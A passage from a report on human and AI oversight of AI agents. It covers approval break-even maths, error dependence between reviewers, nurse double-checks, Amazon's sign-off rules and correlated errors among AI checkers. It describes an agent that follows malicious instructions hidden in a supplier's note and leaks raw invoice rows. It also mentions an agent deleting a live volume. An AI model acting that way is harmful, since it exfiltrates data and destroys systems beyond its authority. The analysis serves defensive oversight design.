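| 10% | 60 minutes | +33 minutes | −3 minutes |
| 20% | 120 minutes | +93 minutes | +21 minutes |

With the weaker reviewer and an error rate of 10%, the check takes more time than it saves, but the company still loses an hour per brief on average. The calculation only compares this check with no check. The company may do better to find a better reviewer, make the errors easier to reverse, or stop using the agent for this work.

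By the same arithmetic, whether a step is worth approving depends heavily on how hard its errors are to undo. In the earlier example, the first merging agent errs in 2% of runs and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors. If approving a merge takes two minutes, approval is worthwhile only if each caught error saves more than 2/(0.02 × 0.6), or about 167 minutes. Separating two records with the help of a backup might take an hour, so approval wouldn't be worthwhile, but it could easily be if the merge destroyed the only copy. With the better agent, which errs in 0.5% of runs, and a reviewer who now misses 80% of its errors, each caught error would have to save more than 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. Critical steps are those where an error would do so much damage that approval is worthwhile even though the agent rarely errs.

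The rule relies on averages, but a company should not treat one error that could bankrupt it as equivalent to a thousand small ones. The loss of a customer's privacy is also hard to express in minutes. The error rate is often unknown too. Lijo notes that showing with 95% confidence that it is below some threshold q requires auditing about 3/q pieces of work and finding no errors. For a threshold of 4.5%, the company would have to audit 67 pieces before it could justify not checking the work. If an error did ten times as much harm, the threshold would be 0.45% and the company would have to audit nearly 670.

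A reviewer can also vary how long they check. Lijo uses a model from search theory in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an existing error. With a κ of 5 minutes, a loss of 600 from a missed error and a repair cost of 10, the best checking time is about 12 minutes at an error rate of 10% and less than one minute at 1%. In both cases, about 0.85% of the work goes out with an error. In this model, a better agent saves the reviewer time but doesn't improve the finished work until it is good enough to need no checking.

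Overestimating the agent's reliability is worse than underestimating it. At a high enough error rate, a reviewer in this example who thinks the agent is ten times more reliable than it is finishes about 12 minutes sooner but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. A reviewer who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is loses only about 7 minutes.

### AI reviewers and a false error rate

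Lijo tested part of this using an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. It received briefs with nine figures about three companies, and some of the briefs contained one planted error. It could look up the company filings line by line. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes lost and an error that got through as 10 hours lost.

When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer mostly checked only when that rate made checking worthwhile. At 2%, the reviewer looked nothing up in three quarters of reviews. At 5%, just above break-even, the reviewer checked every line in 54% of reviews, and from 10% upwards in all of them. The reviewer almost never checked only part of a brief, although in a separate test one lookup caught 32% of the planted errors and three caught 48%.

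Lijo then gave the AI reviewer 40 briefs with an error rate of 30% but told it that the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. When told the true rate, it let none through. Using the experiment's time values, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of loss. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

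The experiment tested one AI model rather than people, and the model's instructions stated the costs. People who review an agent's work seldom know the costs or the error rate. The experiment does show that a reviewer can follow the break-even rule correctly and still let many errors through if given the wrong error rate. The company should therefore estimate the rate from its own audits rather than the vendor's description.

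### How often an agent should ask

The break-even rule treats each step separately, but an early mistake can spoil all the later steps. If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole run succeeds only about 35% of the time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, works out when an agent should pause to limit the work lost to early mistakes.

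In an initial observational study, eight people used existing agents. When a result looked wrong, they generally searched from the beginning for the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked being asked only at the end. They didn't want to approve everything either, and one said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

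The model adds up the time for each part of this routine. If the user has confirmed everything up to step i and the agent next asks after step j, the expected time to finish is:

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × T*(j) + Σ P(first error at step m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + T*(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step m at which the first error could occur, and T*(k) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has confirmed step k. The user has to inspect steps i + 1 to m to find the error, and the agent then redoes steps m to j. The program works backwards from the last step to find the quickest schedule.

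Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 4 of 10, and each step takes 20 seconds. If it asks the user to confirm its work only at the end, it has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If it also asks after step 5, it redoes two steps in 40 seconds but interrupts the user one more time. In a five-step example from the paper, the second step is right only 70% of the time and the later ones 85% or 90%. Once the user has confirmed the first step, the quickest schedule is to ask after the second, third and fifth.

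In an experiment with 48 participants, this schedule cut the average time for a task by 13.54%, from about 265 to 229 seconds, compared with asking only at the end. It reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when the error came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the schedule.

Most of the task time was the agent's running time, so much of the saving came from work the agent didn't have to repeat. The comparison also does not show whether the schedule works better than a simple rule such as asking every four steps. The model assumes that users recognise an error whenever the agent asks, but they failed to identify one in 5 of the 40 trials with existing agents.

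The model's main limitation for choosing critical steps is that it measures mistakes only by the time they take to redo, so deleting a file differs from putting the wrong onion in a shopping basket only in that respect. Zhou and colleagues leave compulsory checks on high-stakes actions to future work. Their schedule is useful for deciding when to look at ordinary work, but the company would have to add checks on critical steps itself.

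### How much review a target requires

A company may also begin with a required level of reliability and ask how much human work it takes to get there. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a way to measure this. In their test, an agent reads a hospital patient's record and answers a question, such as whether the patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a scan. It also states how confident it is. The company accepts answers above a chosen confidence level and sends the rest to a clinician. If a share s of the answers is accepted, the reliability of the whole arrangement is:

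reliability = s × (accuracy of accepted answers) + (1 − s) × (accuracy after human review)

The researchers ran 16 AI systems on 750 cases. They used half the cases to choose each system's confidence threshold and the other half to test whether the arrangement reached 76% reliability with statistical confidence. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to reach the target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better indicated which answers were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the method found no workable threshold for it except sending every case to a person.

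However, no clinician reviewed the cases for this test. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that human review would produce the right answer 90% of the time. If the figure were 80%, the lower bound on GPT-5.4's reliability would fall from 79.7% to about 75.8%, narrowly missing the target with the same amount of review. The assumption also means that no amount of review could raise reliability above 90% in this test.

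The measure is useful for comparing agents, but confidence is a poor way to find critical steps. A mother and daughter who share a name and address look like one customer, so the merging agent might be highly confident in the merge that does the most harm. READY allows a company to add a separate limit on severe losses, but the hospital test counted every wrong answer equally. A sensible policy would require approval for critical steps however confident the agent is, and use confidence to choose what else to review.

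### When permitted steps add up to something forbidden

All of these methods depend on a reviewer being able to judge a step by looking at it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this fails. A user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A reasonable reviewer would approve the request, and the auditor would receive the raw invoice rows.

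In their example, the agent follows malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note, but an agent without such instructions could do the same by attaching the wrong file. Huang describes the general problem as a record of 47 approvals that doesn't show what they lead to. Asking for approval more often would not help much here, because each decision is reasonable given what the reviewer sees.

Hossain and colleagues therefore propose showing the reviewer the consequence of an action as well as the command. Their software records what the agent does and tracks which files it made from which data. When the agent asks for approval, the screen repeats the user's restriction word for word and shows the exact file and recipient. It also shows the combined effect, in this case that the attachment contains material built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the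 recorded events behind this statement. The screen doesn't indicate whether the action breaks the restriction, so the reviewer still has to decide.

They tested this with 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
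| Exact command details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Command details, user's restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the same facts by consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the new screen than with the full log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The new screen should help most with violations that depend on a chain of several steps, but people approved 7 of 30 of these with either screen. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, a far higher share than real reviewers would see.

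The break-even rule gives a rough idea of when the better screen is worth the time. It takes about 17 seconds longer to review than the short description and raises the catch rate from 45% to about 76%. If 1% of requests are unsafe, the extra time is worthwhile when each additional error caught saves more than about an hour and a half. This estimate doesn't include the harm from refusing more legitimate requests.

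The screen also depends on the tracking software, which detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%) in a separate test without people. When the software could block actions by itself, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 malicious runs instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 legitimate runs instead of 104. Where the company can define the restriction precisely enough for software to enforce, blocking looks more effective than asking a person who may approve a quarter of the violations.

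### The case for asking more often

One good argument against limiting approval to a short list of critical steps is that errors take less work to correct early. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the median distance between the original mistake and its visible result was 67% of the run, so a check at the end would usually come after a lot of wasted work. The 29% saving that Zhou and colleagues found for early errors also supports this. But the argument supports only a few early checks, not approval throughout. Users of Claude Code also rejected plans far more often than requests for permission, which suggests that people find more to object to in a plan, although some of those rejections may have been matters of taste.

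The other argument is that nobody can list all the critical steps beforehand. Huang objects that current governance proposals largely rely on identifying high-stakes actions before harm accumulates. A list of the steps in the PocketOS agent's task, for example, would not have included deleting a live volume. Even afterwards it can be hard to agree on the step that mattered. In 37 of 88 runs, the AI annotator used by Wang and colleagues put the original mistake earlier than the step that human labellers had called decisive. (The labellers were looking for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, so this doesn't mean they were wrong.)

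Effects are easier to list than steps. The mail-order company cannot predict everything its agent will try, but it can require approval for any action that permanently deletes data, sends customer information outside the company or changes who has access. It can also make the agent ask before taking any kind of action that isn't on a permitted list. The PocketOS agent would then have had to ask before deleting the volume, whatever its task. A permitted list leads to more prompts at first, and people pay less attention when prompts are frequent, so the company should add harmless actions to the list as it learns what the agent does.

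If the list of effects permitted sending files to the auditor, the agent could still send report.csv. To prevent that, the company needs to either use software that tracks what the file contains or give the agent only the totals.

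## When a second human check is independent

If one reviewer misses 40% of an agent's bad merges, the mail-order company can add a second reviewer. How much this helps depends on how often the second reviewer misses the same errors as the first.

A second check is an *independent verification* if neither the cause of the error nor the reason the first check missed it makes the second check more likely to fail. *Dependence* is how much more likely a check is to fail when another check, or the original worker, has failed. Two reviewers can be dependent without speaking to each other, for example because the company's software hides birth dates from both.

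### Four ways to use a second person

Suppose Ana, the first reviewer, approves merging the mother's and daughter's records and adds the note "same name, same address". Her colleague Ben reads the note before he opens the records. Whether Ben has done his job depends on which procedure the company meant him to follow. The U.S. Department of Energy's handbook on human performance describes several that people easily confuse.

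In peer checking, two people agree on an action before one of them carries it out. Ben can read Ana's note, because the purpose is to discuss the decision. He might well notice a slip, such as a mistyped customer number, but he is less likely to question her conclusion because he starts from it.

In simultaneous checking, which the handbook calls concurrent verification, both people are present during the action and each separately confirms that it is the right one. Plants use it when a wrong action would do immediate harm that a later check could not prevent. Ben fails this standard because he accepted Ana's word on something he was supposed to confirm himself. Even without the note, two people standing side by side can hardly avoid picking up each other's opinions.

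In independent verification, the second person works apart from the first and establishes the facts alone. Ben clearly does not meet this standard. In a plant, this check normally comes after the action, so it is unsuitable when the harm is immediate. An agent can wait, so the company can have two people examine a merge separately before anything changes in the database.

If the company only wants a second signature, Ben passes as soon as he signs. Signatures are easy to count, so a rule that demands "two approvals" tends to turn into this. (The EU's AI Act, which requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications, does at least specify that they verify them separately.)

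### Putting a number on dependence

Nuclear engineers have had a way to account for dependence between checks when estimating human error since the early 1980s. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983) gives methods and estimated error probabilities for assessing the risk of nuclear plants, including the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). In THERP, the analyst splits a job into steps, assigns each step a probability of error, and combines the probabilities. The analyst also judges how much each step or check depends on the one before it, for example from how close together they are in time and place.

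N is the probability that the second check misses an error when it works independently. THERP raises this probability after a first miss, according to five levels of dependence. The fourth column below assumes two checks that each miss 10% of errors. The last column applies the formulas to the first merging agent, where Ana misses 80 of 200 bad merges and Ben alone would miss 40%.

| Dependence | Chance of a second miss after a first | With N = 10% | Both miss | Bad merges that pass Ana and Ben |
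|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1% | 32 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 1.45% | 34 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% | 39 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 5.5% | 56 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% | 80 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that all five formulas have the same form:

P(second miss, given first miss) = a + (1 − a)N

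Here a is the degree of dependence, and it takes the values 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1. It can be thought of as the share of cases in which the second reviewer repeats the first one's miss. In the rest, the second reviewer works independently.

The same numbers follow from ordinary correlation. If two checks have the same miss rate N and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both miss is:

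P(both miss) = N² + ρN(1 − N)

With N = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%, which is 5.5 times what multiplying the two miss rates would give. THERP's high dependence gives the same 5.5%, because dividing the formula by N gives N + ρ(1 − N), which is THERP's formula with ρ in place of a. So for two equally good checks, the degree of dependence is the correlation between their misses.

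A correlation like this can appear even when the reviewers never meet, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose 1,000 out of 10,000 bad merges are hard to spot, and each reviewer misses 700 of those and 300 of the 9,000 easy ones, or 10% of the total. If the reviewers work in separate rooms and their misses are unrelated within the hard group and within the easy group, both miss the same 490 hard merges (70% of 70%) and the same 10 easy ones. Together they miss 5% of all the errors, which is close to high dependence. Separating the reviewers does not reduce this overlap. Someone would have to make the hard merges easier to spot, for instance by showing the birth date.

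### Where THERP's numbers come from

The handbook also estimates how often checkers miss other people's errors. For a routine check, the estimate is 10% if the checker uses written material, such as a procedure or a list, and 20% otherwise. It is 5% for a special, one-off check when something has put the checker on alert, and 1% when the checker has to do something active, such as take a measurement. The estimate for a second checker of a routine task is 50%, and the analyst may assume that a third checker catches nothing.

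These values rest heavily on expert judgement, and the handbook gives them an uncertainty factor of five, so the 10% could be anything from 2% to 50%. The dependence formulas have an even weaker basis. According to Yang and Park, nobody documented a technical basis for the values of a. The handbook recommended revising them once there was data, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

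Yang and Park tried to estimate dependence from experiments in which students ran a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions during a startup, they calculated how much more often the second action failed when the first had failed. The estimates ran from 20% to 100%, which suggests that dependence varies too much for one standard level to represent it. But I would not treat the individual figures as measurements, because each comes from 12 to 16 runs and only one or two joint failures.

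The list leaves out pairs of actions that never failed together. Yang and Park also assumed that the second action would fail independently only 0.1% of the time, although students failed the first actions in 6% to 33% of runs. Assuming 10% instead would cut the lowest estimate of dependence from 20% to 11%. And each pair was two consecutive actions by one operator, not one person checking another.

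*A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also lists scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's persistent limitations. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has developed a newer model of how a first failure changes the situation in which people take later actions. THERP's formulas remain useful for showing how quickly dependence reduces the benefit of a second check, but the mail-order company can't use them to work out how often Ben will miss an error that Ana missed.

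### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have the most experience with second checks. Many require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before one of them gives it to the patient. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies of very uneven quality. Of the three good ones, one found an association between double-checking and fewer errors, one found no association, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the rule. No study measured whether patients came to less harm. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from checks in which one nurse had influenced the other.

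So the review found insufficient evidence that double-checking works, but it did not show that it doesn't. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* goes further and calls double-checking ineffective as nurses carry it out, but suggests that vague definitions and poor reporting of adherence may explain the result.

Westbrook and colleagues (2021) looked at what nurses actually do. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Other researchers, who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose, compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses:

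| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

In a primed check, one nurse gives the other information that may influence the result, as Ana's note influenced Ben. An administrator who counted completed double checks would have seen a compliance rate above 90%. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of why nurses skip or shorten these checks, also warns that a record of a completed check doesn't show that the check was independent.

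Where the hospital required double checks, they made no significant difference to the odds of an error. The odds were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The rule requiring two people rarely led to independent checks, and the study included only 36 of them, too few to show whether independent checking works.

For 1,577 other doses the double check was optional, and nurses chose to do one for 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses they double-checked. This may be because a nurse who asks for a second opinion has a real doubt and the colleague takes it seriously, or because the nurses who ask are more careful. An observational study cannot easily separate the two explanations.

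*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. The second nurse therefore reduced errors by 29%, as if she had missed 71% of the errors that got past the first, whereas THERP estimates that a second checker misses 50%. The reduction amounts to one fewer error in about 1,160 doses. A double check took 6.4 minutes on average in the children's hospital, and at that pace preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

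Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) lists several ways second checks fail. A primed checker tends to see what the first nurse saw (confirmation bias). A junior nurse may defer to a senior one, and each may rely on the other to be thorough. The consultancy Human Reliability (2024) describes focus groups in which intensive-care nurses blamed workload, the routine nature of the checks and a ward layout that made it hard to find a second checker. A nurse who has to search for a colleague will probably accept a quick signature.

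### Sharing the job of watching a machine

Reviewing an agent differs from double-checking in hospitals because the work being checked is a machine's, and people often give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants (automation bias). In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) tested whether a second person would reduce this bias. Students flew simulated flights, alone or in pairs, with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes recommended an action that the other instruments contradicted. The pairs were as likely as the individuals to overlook the unreported problems and to follow the wrong recommendations.

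Mosier and colleagues repeated the comparison with professional aircrews in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), and the errors persisted. The crews were doing something close to peer checking. The two pilots could talk to each other and saw the same displays, so a false indication reached both at once.

A second person can also make the first one less careful, because people put less effort into a task when they share it. Psychologists call this *social loafing*. Domeinski and colleagues reported in *Human Redundancy in Automation Monitoring* (2007) that people who shared the monitoring of an automated process checked it less than people who worked alone. Dietlind Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring: Four Eyes Don't See More Than Two, if Everyone Turns a Blind Eye* (2018) found a similar drop in a simulated job where people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks.

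In an experiment by Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (*Lean Back or Lean In?*, 2023), 42 people searched images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone. The other half received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked, and the robot had missed five defects. People who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five (a 16% miss rate), while people who worked after the robot found 3.3 (a 34% miss rate).

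Both groups took their time, inspected almost the whole surface of the boards, and rated their effort as high. The researchers concluded that people working with the robot had probably looked at the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. A company could not detect this by logging how long its reviewers spend on each case, because the times would look normal.

Both groups searched for the same five defects, so the difference can't be due to some defects being harder than others. In THERP's formula, an N of 16% and a miss rate of 34% after the robot's miss give a dependence of (0.34 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.16), or about 21%, which is between moderate and high. But the participants both shared the task with the robot and saw its marks, so the experiment can't separate loafing from the effect of seeing the marks. The first checker was also a robot, and people may rely more or less on a human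 colleague.

Loafing alone would not usually make two reviewers worse than one. If two people each missed 34% of errors independently, 11.6% would get past both, fewer than the 16% that one careful person misses. A correlation of about 0.2 between their misses would cancel this advantage, and two distracted reviewers looking at the same screen could easily reach that.

### What a second reviewer of an agent needs

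The first requirement is separate evidence. If Ana and Ben both read the agent's summary, which lists the names and addresses as matching, a mistake in it misleads them both. Ben should open something the agent didn't write, such as the original order forms with their birth dates. THERP's lower estimate for active checks supports this, because a checker who takes a measurement gets new information. Yang and Park found that dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when two actions used different areas of the operator's screen, but their sample was small, so this is only weak support.

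Ben also has to reach his own conclusion before he sees Ana's. Patient Safety Solutions gives similar advice for nurses, who should compare their answers only after each has finished. Ben should likewise read the agent's stated reasons last. If the company sends him only the merges that Ana approved, he knows her verdict even if her note is hidden. The company can avoid this by sending each case to both of them at the same time, or by mixing in some merges that she rejected. With a mix, he could still guess that she approved most of them, but he would not know her verdict on any particular one.

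Each reviewer needs to record a decision and be personally responsible for it. *Social Loafing* (Karau and Williams, 1993) analysed 78 studies and found that people loaf less when others can evaluate their individual contribution. A joint signature doesn't show who checked what. If Ana and Ben each record a verdict with a reason, a later audit can show which of them missed the mother and daughter. Ana should also know that the company judges her on her own misses, even when Ben catches them. Otherwise, she may leave the difficult cases to him.

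None of this helps if Ben has only thirty seconds for the review. In the search model Lijo used, where finding an existing error takes five minutes on average, a reviewer has a 33% chance of finding it within two minutes and an 86% chance within ten. If a company adds a second reviewer without reducing anyone's other work, that reviewer will probably sign off without enough time to check properly.

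A second check that meets these conditions takes a lot of time. In 10,000 runs of the first merging agent, Ana correctly rejects 120 bad merges and wrongly rejects 490 good ones, which leaves 9,390 for Ben. At two minutes each, he needs 313 hours. If he is independent, he catches 48 of the 80 bad merges that Ana missed, or one every 6.5 hours. With high dependence, he catches 24, or one every 13 hours. Ana spent less than three hours for each bad merge she caught. If Ben also rejects 5% of the good merges that reach him, he wrongly blocks about 465 more.

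For ordinary merges, the company would do better to improve its backups. A second reviewer makes sense for the few critical steps where one missed error can do far more damage than a loss of 13 hours. Even for those steps, it may be better to have software block the error. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices ranks checklists and double checks only fourth among seven ways to reduce medication errors, below measures such as equipment that won't accept the wrong connection.

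Reviewers who are kept apart can still benefit from talking to each other if they wait until both have recorded a verdict. They can then combine what they know. A question from Ben, for example, might make Ana remember that the mother has a daughter. When their verdicts differ, the disagreement also shows them where to look.

### Senior sign-off at Amazon

In March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced a second human check. A senior engineer would have to approve any change that a junior or mid-level engineer had made with AI assistance. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* noted that Amazon had always had ordinary code reviews, and that only the special approval for AI-assisted work was new.

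Amazon told Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, that junior and mid-level engineers do not need such a sign-off. In its own statement, Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false, that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code.

NDTV, relaying Business Insider, describes a different rule. Internal documents reportedly announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, during which two people have to review an engineer's change. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) also cites an internal note about adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop. The denial and this second rule may both be accurate, because the rule as reported depends on which system the change affects, not on whether the engineer used AI.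 If so, it is the better rule, because a mistake in the checkout does the same damage whoever wrote it.

If the senior sign-off existed as first reported, the senior engineer would probably see the same proposed change and explanation as the junior one. In the one incident that Amazon connects with an AI tool, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A senior engineer who checked the advice against the same wiki would have found that the two agreed. One who remembered how the system had changed, or looked at the live system, might have caught the mistake. Seniority makes this more likely, but the reported rule doesn't require anyone to consult a second source.

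The senior engineer also knows the first verdict before signing off, since a junior engineer submits only work that he or she already thinks is acceptable. Deference would be less of a problem than in many hospitals, because a senior engineer has little reason to defer to a junior one. The risk is that the junior engineer will check less carefully, expecting someone more experienced to find the mistakes.

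The arrangement looks better on responsibility, because a named person approves each change and colleagues can later see who it was. But holding that person responsible is fair only if they have a realistic chance of finding the error. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, which discusses the reported Amazon rule, uses Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails. A senior engineer who has to sign hundreds of changes a week could be in this position.

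Time is the weakest point. Amazon has cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October 2025, and an employee quoted in PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* called the daily workload "untenable". The developer mentioned earlier, working with agents, increased their output to between 10,000 and 20,000 lines a week. A senior engineer who approved the work of four such developers would need 80 to 160 hours a week to read it at 500 lines an hour, which is fast for a careful review. Amazon's engineers may produce much less, but the senior engineer also has other work.

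Eric Brandwine, a security engineer at Amazon, doubts that repeated approvals can work at all. In an interview recounted in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026), he said that people do a good job of approving agents' actions at first but "pretty quickly" do a poor one. He prefers automated limits, narrow permissions and a named owner for each agent. Hembree points out that Amazon sells the services that run such agents and would profit if customers dropped the human checkpoint. Brandwine offers no data for his observation, although it is consistent with what happened to double checks in the children's hospital.

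So the sign-off, as reported, would be a second check by an expert, with high dependence on the first. At THERP's high dependence level, a second reviewer who would miss 10% of errors when working alone still catches 45% of the errors the first reviewer missed. Amazon could make the sign-off more useful by limiting it to changes that can take down the checkout or destroy data, and by having the senior engineer predict the change's effect from the code and the live system before reading the junior engineer's explanation.

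Neither version of the rule would help with a change that skips review. NDTV reports that Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in an outage on 5 March, after someone deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval process. To prevent that kind of failure, the deployment software has to block any change that lacks the required approvals.

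## AI systems as independent checkers

Ben would need 313 hours to review the merges that Ana approved. An AI model could read the same records far faster, and Anthropic has already handed most approvals in Claude Code to an automated check. But the merging agent is also an AI model, and a second model may misread the same pair of records for the same reason.

### Separate programs with the same mistakes

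Software engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on 1 input in 1,000 and their failures are unrelated, at least two fail on only about 3 inputs in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such failures are unrelated. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all the programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a reference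 program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. If the failures had been unrelated, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). It actually happened 1,255 times. Program 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Program 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on all of those too, although it failed on fewer than 1 input in 1,000 overall.

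Some students had made the same mistake. For example, the program had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line, and more than one student checked for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, like the hard merges in the earlier example, or that testing removes the individual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They did not blame the specification. If testing does leave the common mistakes, an agent's work that has passed its tests will contain a larger share of errors that another model would also make.

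The experiment used one small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. They also counted every case in which two versions failed on the same input, even when the wrong answers differed, though a voting system would at least notice the difference. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained of inaccurate statements about what they had done.

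Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two models picked wrong answers at random on a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same provider had more errors in common, and so did larger and more accurate models, even from different providers.

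In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend, in which models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. They measured similarity by how often two models make the same mistakes, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. AI models that graded other models' answers also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. If the trend continues, a company that buys the best agent and the best checker may get two systems that miss the same cases.

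In 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents from five vendors, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). The agents wrote 69 programs from the original specification. Shape of Code compares how often two or more programs failed on the same input with what independence predicts:

| Programs | Expected if unrelated | Actual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
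| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 | 10 |
| Agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 | 71 |
| Agents, Python | 57 | 424 | 7 |
| Agents, Rust | 6 | 424 | 71 |

The agents' totals are almost identical in the three languages, which suggests that the same few hundred inputs caused trouble each time. Using several vendors clearly did not make the failures independent, but the totals pool all the vendors, so they don't show whether it helped a little. A second version can still be worth having. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* cites work by Hatton, who found useful gains in reliability even without independence.

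### Context, model and incentive

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) adapts the rules for independent verification of critical software to AI agents. Three forms of independence matter most for an AI checker.

Independence of *context* means that the checker doesn't see the agent's conversation, reasons or tests. The merging agent's checker would get the two customer records and the matching rule, but not the agent's note, "same name, same address". This is the same rule as the one that Ben should not read Ana's note. It is easy to arrange, since the company only has to start a new session of the same model.

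Independence of *model* means that a different model does the checking, preferably one from another provider. Two sessions of the same model have the same training and may miss the same errors, however carefully the company separates them.

Independence of *incentive* means that nobody rewards the checker for letting work through. If the company adjusts the checker's instructions whenever merges pile up, but never when a bad merge gets through, it will end up with a lenient checker, whichever model it uses. Sion and April add that the agent should not be able to start, configure or stop its own checker.

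### Three services and 46 seeded faults

Sion and April tested the first two forms on three small programs that imitate online services, each with a specification of ten requirements. They wrote the one for documents and payments themselves, and had AI models from Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen family write the ones for room booking and equipment loans. Each program had a correct reference version and a set of seeded faults, with 46 faults across the three programs. Each fault was a single small change to the reference version that passed the basic tests but failed a hidden, more thorough set.

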